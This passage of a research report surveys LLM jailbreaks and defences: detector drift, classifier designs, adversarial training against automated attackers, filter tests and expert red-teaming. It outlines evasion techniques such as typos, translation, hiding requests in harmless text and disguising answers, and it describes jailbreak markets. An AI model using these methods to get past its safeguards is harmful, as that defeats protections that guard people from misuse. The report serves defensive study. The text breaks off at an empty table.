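The safeguard was less effective against reworded prompts. Random typos in 1% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, typos in 5% raised it to 77.8%, and typos in 10% raised it to 85.7%. Machine translation into Chinese and back raised it to 60.0%. Across all the prompts, the most effective kind of rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, still well below the 68.5% in March. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and for the best prompt, fewer than four rewordings on average were enough to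 beat the original success rate.

These results also bear on whether providers patch the jailbreaks they find online. The large, widely shared groups of prompts lost somewhat more of their effect than the small ones, and the three prompts that still worked more than 80% of the time all came from small groups. One would expect this if OpenAI had based its patches on popular prompts. But the small groups also lost most of their effect, so OpenAI must either have collected obscure prompts too or built a safeguard that generalised to them.

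People can also stop sharing a jailbreak for other reasons. Shen and colleagues suggest that patches may have ended the spread of the basic "Do Anything Now" prompts, but the last such prompt in their data dates from October 11, almost four weeks before the November snapshot. OpenAI may have patched the ChatGPT website earlier, or users may have moved on to newer prompts.

### Keeping a detector up to date

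A provider can retrain a small classifier much more often than a large model, so retraining the classifier is a convenient way to respond to new jailbreaks. But a classifier learns from past examples, and it may miss new jailbreaks as people change their methods and the inputs come to differ from those examples, a problem called distribution shift.

Piet and colleagues built a dataset to measure how quickly this happens, as a substitute for companies' real traffic, which is private. It covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. About 900 of the jailbreaks are the relabelled ones from Shen and colleagues, and the harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

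The other 3,000 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on whether prompts worked. The researchers estimated each prompt's votes on each day from 188 archived copies of the site. They then simulated which prompts people would have used, drawing ten a day. On average, half the simulated users chose prompts in proportion to each prompt's total votes, and the rest in proportion to how fast its votes were rising.

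Suppose an old prompt has 300 votes and gains one a day, while a newer one has 100 and gains nine. The first kind of user picks the newer prompt 25% of the time and the second kind picks it 90% of the time, so the newer prompt makes up 57.5% of the day's sample on average. Sampling this way makes the popularity of prompts in the dataset change roughly as it did on the site. The researchers then attached a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

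A detector trained on the first month of data, using a language model with 3 billion weights, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first. Over the next nine months, with no further training, its miss rate rose to 5.5%.

They also tried retraining it every week. In one version, people labelled all the new requests. In the other, the current detector labelled them itself, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. These are the average miss rates over the whole period, at two settings for false positives (harmless requests that the detector flags):

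| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, with 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed, with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector could improve by learning from its own answers because jailbreaks changed gradually. A new variant usually had enough in common with older ones for the current detector to recognise it. Training on that variant then helped the next detector recognise the variants people derived from it.

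The false positive rate matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At the 0.1% setting, the retrained detector would catch 997 jailbreaks and block 999 harmless requests. At the 1% setting, it would catch one more jailbreak and block about 9,000 more harmless requests.

Self-labelling worked only when the first detector was good enough, because later versions were trained on its mistakes. When the researchers trained the first detector on one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting, slightly more than a detector they never retrained.

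There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 76 distinct prompts, paired with different requests. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, which means much of the later change in this part of the data may come from shifting votes rather than new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, but a real attacker can change a blocked prompt and try again.

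The false positive rate could also differ in a real service. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a detector tuned on a curated set of harmless prompts may flag a very different share of real users' requests. WildChat's requests came from real users, but only from one service in one year.

### Finding jailbreaks unlike earlier ones

Gradual retraining helps little against a completely new kind of jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues built a second detector that classifies prompts by what they do rather than how they are worded.

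When a model gives a harmful answer, the system uses a language model to separate the user's request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. The system then adds that text to ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the text a universal jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, this method found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It found only 81.5% of all attempts, since it doesn't flag those that fail. It therefore did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks.

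The researchers also tried two types of jailbreak written by software, neither of which appeared in the training data. Among those that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, while the behaviour-based detector caught 51% and 79%. The behaviour-based detector needs the model's answer and several further queries, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks for analysts than to blocking them immediately. The provider must then train its classifier on the new jailbreaks, possibly from only a few examples.

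Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new methods in a different way. Their system examines a run of attack prompts and tests whether any known method could have produced it. For each prompt, it uses the target model's internal signals to measure how far the prompt lies from past examples of each known method. It then calculates *p*, roughly the share of those past examples that lie at least as far away. A small *p* means that the method is a poor explanation for the prompt, so the evidence against the method is

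−log *p*

The system averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm if that average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

For example, suppose there are two known methods and the threshold is 2. A method's own prompts average about 1, so if the averages are 1.0 and 4.0, the prompts fit the first method well. The lower average is below the threshold, so the system raises no alarm. If the averages are 3.5 and 4.0, the prompts fit neither method, and the system raises an alarm once both averages have stayed above 2 for three prompts.

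In tests, this system detected 45.8% of new sources, where a source means an attack method used on a particular model. A version that uses the stream's whole history detected 64.8%, but old prompts can keep affecting its decisions after the attacker switches methods. When either version was added to an existing safeguard, the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were caught rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Many new methods still go undetected, and because the system needs a run of prompts, it can't catch a jailbreak that someone uses only once.

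### Sharing and selling since 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 43% of them and Reddit 31%. The collection didn't include websites like FlowGPT, so these figures can't show whether sharing had moved back to forums.

Gasmi and colleagues tried each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. Harmful content appeared in 2.0% of the tests, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference between 2.0% and the 68.5% from 2023 doesn't measure how much safer models became, because many of the alterations may have spoiled prompts that worked, and the 2023 test included questions that models often answered without a jailbreak. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts for up to 180 days, but they tested the prompts only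 once in this study, so the results don't show how long they kept working.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in conversations with chatbots were hardly more complex than ordinary messages by most measures. Over time, users' messages stayed about equally complex while the models' replies became less toxic, which suggests that safeguards improved. However, an average over so many conversations is weak evidence about the most skilled attackers.

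Public sharing has since become harder. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had grown from 13,500 users in Shen and colleagues' 2023 study to more than 229,000. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that former members were gathering on Discord, and that X would prohibit jailbreaking in its terms of service from January 15, 2026. The Reddit forum had supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in the 2023 study, so researchers also lost a source they relied on.

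Anyone who finds a working jailbreak has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it gives the provider a chance to patch it. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that some people share their methods widely while others hoard them so that companies won't close the loophole first. Finders can also report a jailbreak to the company, but someone who wants to keep using it gains nothing from that, and may lose it by telling even a few friends.

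A company may know about a jailbreak that still works. The same article describes a loophole in Claude that remained open weeks after the security firm LayerX reported it. Closing it might have stopped attackers from using Claude against computer networks, but it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

Some people now try to make money from jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) mentions a forum user who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. This is one user's claim, and it doesn't show that the prompts worked.

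*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim went from giving away jailbreaks for Claude Opus in March to marketing a product by June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates the first post to March 31 and the product, an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, to June 21. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

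Trim claimed that one of the March methods worked in 90% of attempts, but this figure deserves little weight because Trim went on to sell a product. Publishing the methods didn't stop Trim from later building a business on them, and it may have served as advertising. A tool like this can also spread a jailbreak to people who never see its text, so researchers who collect prompts would miss much of the jailbreak's use.

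### What public collections miss

The most obvious gap in these collections is jailbreaks shared in private groups. Shen and colleagues found their six Discord servers through a public directory, which a group that wanted secrecy would avoid. The jailbreaks missing from their data are probably more effective than average, since people have the most reason to hide the ones that work best.

Failed attempts are also mostly missing, because people rarely post prompts that didn't work. JailbreakChat let users vote against a prompt, but only if someone had thought it worth submitting. Without the failures, nobody can tell from these collections how many attempts it takes to find a working jailbreak, or whether finding one has become harder.

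The collections also don't record what people did with the answers. A model can answer a prohibited question wrongly, or repeat what any search engine would have found. In calculating their success rate, Shen and colleagues gave an answer about political lobbying the same weight as one about writing malware. Lobbying had the highest success rate of the 13 topics across the six models.

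## Experiments on defences and patches

Collections of public jailbreaks contain little about how providers respond to them. Researchers, many of them at AI companies, have tested parts of that response in experiments. The results suggest that a provider can patch a known kind of jailbreak quickly and with fairly few resources, and that the patch often covers new variants. It is much harder to show that a patch will keep working against someone who is trying to get around it.

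### The patching loop

To patch a jailbreak, a provider has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Notice the attack. Monitoring may flag a suspicious conversation, an outsider may send in a report, or the company's own testers may find the jailbreak first.
2. Reproduce it. Testers run the attack many times, on several prohibited requests, to learn how often and how widely it works.
3. Generate variants. One prompt is too little to train on, so a language model writes many more that use the same trick.
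4. Retrain. The company trains a safety classifier to block the variants, or trains the model itself to refuse them. It mixes in harmless requests so that the system doesn't learn to block everything.
5. Measure false positives on ordinary traffic, and adjust the threshold if there are too many.
6. Release the update and watch for attempts to get around it.

Retraining a classifier is usually quicker than retraining the model, which produces a new snapshot. But a fix made in the model also protects businesses that use it without the classifier.

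In December 2025, OpenAI described how it had patched the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Its automated testing had found a new class of prompt injections, and it responded by releasing a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains updated agents against its best automated attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. Prompt injections differ from jailbreaks in that the user is the victim, but a provider could patch a jailbreak in the same way. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

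### Why small false positive rates matter

In the earlier example of Piet and colleagues' detector, one request in a thousand was a jailbreak, and a false positive rate of 0.1% meant about one false alarm for each jailbreak caught. The ratio gets worse when harmful requests are rarer. If only 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with the same false positive rate blocks this many harmless ones:

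0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Even if the classifier catches all 100 harmful requests, an analyst searching the blocked requests for new jailbreaks will find about ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

Suppose a patch raises the number of harmful requests caught from 90 to 99, but doubles the false positive rate to 0.2%. It stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the nine are about biological weapons, but not if they are requests for explicit stories. The patch would also affect people such as chemistry students and security engineers more than others, because their harmless requests are the most likely to resemble harmful ones.

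### Patching from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most closely resembles the patching loop. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. They tested how well a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few examples, rather than looking for a defence that never fails.

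The researchers used six known attack strategies, such as steering a conversation gradually towards a prohibited subject or putting a request in code. For each strategy, they prepared some attacks for the defences to learn from, some test attacks of the same kind, and some test attacks that used a changed version of the strategy. For example, a defence that had learned from one kind of code was tested on another. Each set contained different harmful requests, so a defence couldn't do well just by memorising them.

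To generate variants, they gave a language model with 70 billion weights one of the observed jailbreaks. The model first summarised the trick, then wrote a new prompt that used it for a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts per strategy and used the results in five defences:

| Defence | What it did with the examples and variants |
|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | A language model wrote rules that block prompts containing certain patterns |
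| Fine-tuned classifier | Further training changed the weights of a classifier that reads each request |
| Simple classifier | A small statistical model learned from numerical summaries of the prompts |
| Classifier with examples | The classifier saw the five most similar known attacks in its own context |
| Defensive text | A language model wrote a passage to add to the user's message |

The fine-tuned classifier did best. After it had seen one example of each strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using the changed versions 93.6% less often. If half of all attempts had succeeded beforehand, those reductions would leave success rates of about 0.2% and 3.2%. The text-matching rules also worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect against the changed ones. These results are averages over GPT-4o and two small open models.

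The fourth defence relies on in-context learning, while the second changes the classifier's weights. For this task, changing the weights worked better.

When the researchers trained the classifier only on the single examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. Training it on variants generated with 1,000 attempts per strategy lowered that to about 1.3%. Using the most capable model to write the variants, instead of the weakest, cut the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

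Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. But Peng and colleagues took harmless requests for both training and testing from WildChat, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that dataset. A company's own traffic could produce more false positives.

The experiment also made the provider's job easier. It assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, which someone has to do in practice. And the researchers had fixed the changed attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a provider responds might design attacks around that response.

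Even a good patch comes too late to stop the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues therefore think this approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges with a jailbroken model, because the provider has time to act before much harm is done. It offers little protection when a single answer could cause a disaster.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

For the most dangerous subjects, a provider needs a classifier that works before the first attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains one from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the classifier should block and allow. In its chemical weapons example, the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines.

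A language model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The software then translates and rewords these examples and combines some of them with known jailbreak techniques. An automated attacker adds more examples, and the researchers include harmless requests collected from contractors. The list of permitted subjects helps keep the classifier from flagging all chemistry as harmful. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training data.

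The 2025 system used two classifiers. The first read the user's input and was trained to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the second. The second read only the model's answer. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still generating it, so if the classifier waited for the end, the user would already have seen the answer.

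In automated tests on jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on the Claude website by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Those results come from an improved version of the system. The prototype that people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more had a much higher refusal rate, so its record doesn't show how well the improved version would have withstood those attacks.

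### Screening the whole exchange at lower cost

Anthropic's further testing found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, which made it hard for the input classifier to recognise. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive a poor answer, although less damaging disguises may exist, given the gap between the two scores.

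The researchers fixed both weaknesses with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This cost 50% more than the earlier pair, so they looked for savings. First they had a smaller classifier check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one. The smaller classifier could afford many false alarms because it couldn't refuse anything by itself. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one costs a third of that, the average cost is

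1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal signals by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed those signals to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion weights. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute figure fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

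Training the probe was awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm over the harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's estimate of harm was highest. The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless without a penalty, but a confident false alarm receives a large one. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

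When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65. The system blocks the exchange if the result is above its threshold. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard for Fable 5.1 also uses a probe followed by a classifier.

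Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
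| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large, but the security gain from the last step is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the previous design's rate they would have found fewer than two, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Testers in the paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the previous design, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

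Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that fall can't have come from the new architecture, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

### Training against automated attackers

Classifiers don't fix the model's own weaknesses. Developers try to reduce them with adversarial training, which means attacking the model and then training it to respond properly to the attacks. Most of the recent evidence is about prompt injection.

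*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. The researchers created simulated conversations containing private information and used automated attacks to search for hidden instructions that would make the model leak it. For each successful attack, they generated a response in which the model ignored the instruction and finished the user's task. They then trained the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning.

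The researchers tested the resulting model, Gemini 2.5, on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers ran the automated attackers against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best attack succeeded in 53.6% of cases in an email test and 94.6% in a calendar test. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference.

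Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information reduced the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning works well in a test where sharing the information is always wrong, but users sometimes want an assistant to share it with people they trust.

OpenAI has gone further by training the attacker too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. In each round, the software picks a task for a defending model and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as the body of an email. The attacker tests different versions of the text on the defender and submits the best one. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then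 updates both models.

In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as it found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. This resembles the patching loop, but it runs automatically and doesn't wait for real users to be attacked. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

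OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replicated prompt-injection contest, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Some of that advantage came from practising on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had not practised on the target, and considerably better when it had.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one class of attack, which imitates the model's own written reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time, and that the training didn't reduce other abilities or cause extra refusals.

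A model trained on one attacker's work should do well against that attacker, so tests on unfamiliar material matter more. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets, and all attacks on coding agents, out of the training to use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test and 89% in the best, so the training carried over to new situations, but the failure rates were still far above 0.05%.

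GPT-Red was also trained on jailbreaks, with a higher reward the closer the defender's answer came to the most harmful one possible. But Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on jailbreaks of this kind, so its success against prompt injection is only indirect evidence that the method would patch them.

### Does training only extend a list?

Jasmine Cui, a researcher who has tested models for leading AI companies, argues that training on known attacks amounts to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no such list is complete (*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, MIT Technology Review, July 2026).

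The objection is based on research by Cui, Charles Ye and Dylan Hadfield-Menell into how models identify the source of each part of their context. Software marks which text comes from the user, the developer or the model itself, but the researchers found that models rely more on a text's style than on these markers. When they rewrote attacks so that the style no longer resembled the model's own reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Willison (2026) quotes their conclusion that, unless models can really tell these sources apart, defending against injections will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game".

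Training does more than add items to a list, since it clearly helps against attacks that aren't on the list. Peng and colleagues' classifier blocked most attacks that used variations of strategies it had seen, and GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks from fields left out of its training. But Cui is right that success on some new attacks doesn't guarantee success on others, as Gemini's calendar test showed. Google's researchers similarly write that any protection against unknown attacks can't be quantified.

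The attacks that imitate a model's reasoning are a test of the objection, because Cui and Ye found them independently of GPT-Red. Training has since made the forms that OpenAI tested far less effective. GPT-5.6 may be better at telling its own reasoning from other text, or it may only have learned to recognise this kind of imitation. Success rates on similar attacks can't show which is true. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, says companies' combined defences have made leading models much harder to attack with prompt injections, but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses.

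### Testing models together with their filters

Many jailbreak studies attack a model on its own, although commercial products usually add filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the whole pipeline in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*), using ten published attack methods, seven models and six filters. Each of their 417 harmful requests had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request about making a bomb was matched with one about the history of bomb technology.

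Filters often made attacks far less successful. One automated attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 98% of the time without a filter, but only 8% of attempts passed when Meta's LlamaGuard checked both the request and the answer. A gradual attack over several messages succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4o alone, but only 4% of attempts got past LlamaGuard. Real success rates with the filter could be even lower, because an attempt that passes both checks may have produced only a refusal.

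A filter can also look effective simply because it blocks too much. Xin and colleagues therefore tested the filters on the plain requests, with no jailbreak added:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample (measured on jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
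| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every jailbreak in the study, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its high detection rate means very little. The reasoning model o3 caught almost as many jailbreaks and distinguished them from harmless requests fairly well, but it was slow and cost nearly one cent per sample, or about $9,600 per million. LlamaGuard offered perhaps the best balance. Its 6% false positive rate would be far too high in ordinary traffic, but the study's harmless requests were unusually hard to classify, and most real requests don't resemble questions about bombs.

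The results also varied widely between attacks. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks got past GradSafe every time on GPT-4o, but only 2% of attempts got past o3. A provider that tested its filter on only one or two attacks could easily misjudge it.

Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That seems right for people who try a published method unchanged on a filtered product. But most of these attacks were designed to fool models, not filters, and the researchers didn't have the budget to refine them extensively. Defences look stronger against fixed attacks than against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were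 near zero.

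## Timed attacks by experts and bug bounties

Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so companies and governments also let skilled people attack it and change their methods as they go. The results of these tests show that the best safeguards have become much harder to break, but they provide much less evidence about how long a repair lasts.

### Timing the experts

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading AI models, often in partnership with their developers. In its safeguard tests, experts act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model of similar ability. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts had found such a jailbreak for every system they tested.

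A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every system the same result, so the institute compares how much expert time each attack took. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) called this a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was looking for better ones.

In the best-known comparison, the experts tested two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and over 7 hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. They used an already public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. The two attacks worked about equally well.

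The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as an improvement "between model generations". But the institute did not name the two models or say that the same company had made both, so some of the 40-fold gap could be a difference between companies rather than progress over time. When the institute attacked recent models from different providers, again on biological misuse, one took about 30 minutes and another about 5 hours.

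The subject of the request makes at least as much difference. On one model, the experts needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have built extra classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Davies thinks this difference explains why a company's impressive test results for a new model can be accurate even though people on social media often respond immediately with offensive things it has written, since the tests and the posts concern different requests.

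More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, although they might be expected to understand better what a user is up to. The institute compared how well each model resisted the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The link was weak, with an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness.

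The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. It adds that a capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker classifier cannot read. GPQA is only one measure of ability, but the result suggests that jailbreaks will not go away simply because models get smarter.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

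OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

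OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the updated ones.

The results for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are harder to interpret because two accounts seem to conflict. Anthropic concluded in the model's system card that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to CNAS's summary of the card, experts in the institute's test developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

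Yet days after the release, Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The statement lists the institute among the testers, who together had spent thousands of hours on the model.

Both accounts can be true because they measure different things. The CNAS summary describes how far the institute's jailbreak could take a task, from one answer to a long series of actions, but not how many kinds of task it unlocked. CNAS's own scheme for judging jailbreaks treats these as separate qualities, called depth and universality. A jailbreak might guide an agent through a long task and still work for only one kind of task.

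In its statement, Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unlocks a wide range of cybersecurity abilities. The institute's usual definition requires only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests, so a jailbreak could be universal by the institute's definition but not by Anthropic's.

This seems the most likely explanation, since otherwise Anthropic would have contradicted its own system card within days. But the company was arguing against a government restriction at the time and had an obvious interest in the stricter definition. It also predicted in its statement that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

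### A bounty nobody fully won

The institute's tests rely on a small team. A bug bounty instead offers money to many outsiders, which brings in more ideas and a wider range of skill.

Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty for the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked. Participants tried to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions the model answered, and paid out $95,000 in all.

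The researchers estimated the participants' hours from usage logs, calibrated against answers to a paid survey. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Respondents may have overstated their hours, which would make all three figures too high.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. When the researchers required the full detail, no report answered more than five. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but it depended on a software fault that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

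The rules helped the attackers in some ways. The researchers explained how the system worked, told participants which answers had passed and, for most of the programme, let them try once more. A real attacker with little training would not know whether an answer was good. But answers earned money once they reached half the full detail, so participants had little reason to look for better ones. The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the Claude website, too much for a usable product.

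Many of the best reports succeeded because participants exploited the marking scheme rather than the safeguards. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to write answers so long that they happened to include many of the points the automatic grader checked for. The number of successful answers therefore probably overstates how much dangerous help participants obtained.

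Even real partial success may not be worth much to someone attempting a long technical process. Suppose the process has ten steps, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, and every step is essential. The chance of getting all ten is then

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. This simplifies a model that Sharma and colleagues used, which also allowed for partial answers. It assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find the missing ones elsewhere, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate of risk.

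A bounty can also fail to turn up a universal jailbreak that a few people could find. If one in a hundred people with similar skill and time could find one, the chance that none of 183 participants would do so is 0.99¹⁸³, or about 16%. Once one attacker finds a jailbreak and shares it, others can use it too.

### The later classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues used a similar programme, with eight questions, to test the four designs compared in the previous section. They counted serious weaknesses and also universal jailbreaks, defined as those that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the full detail.

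| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Hours the finders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
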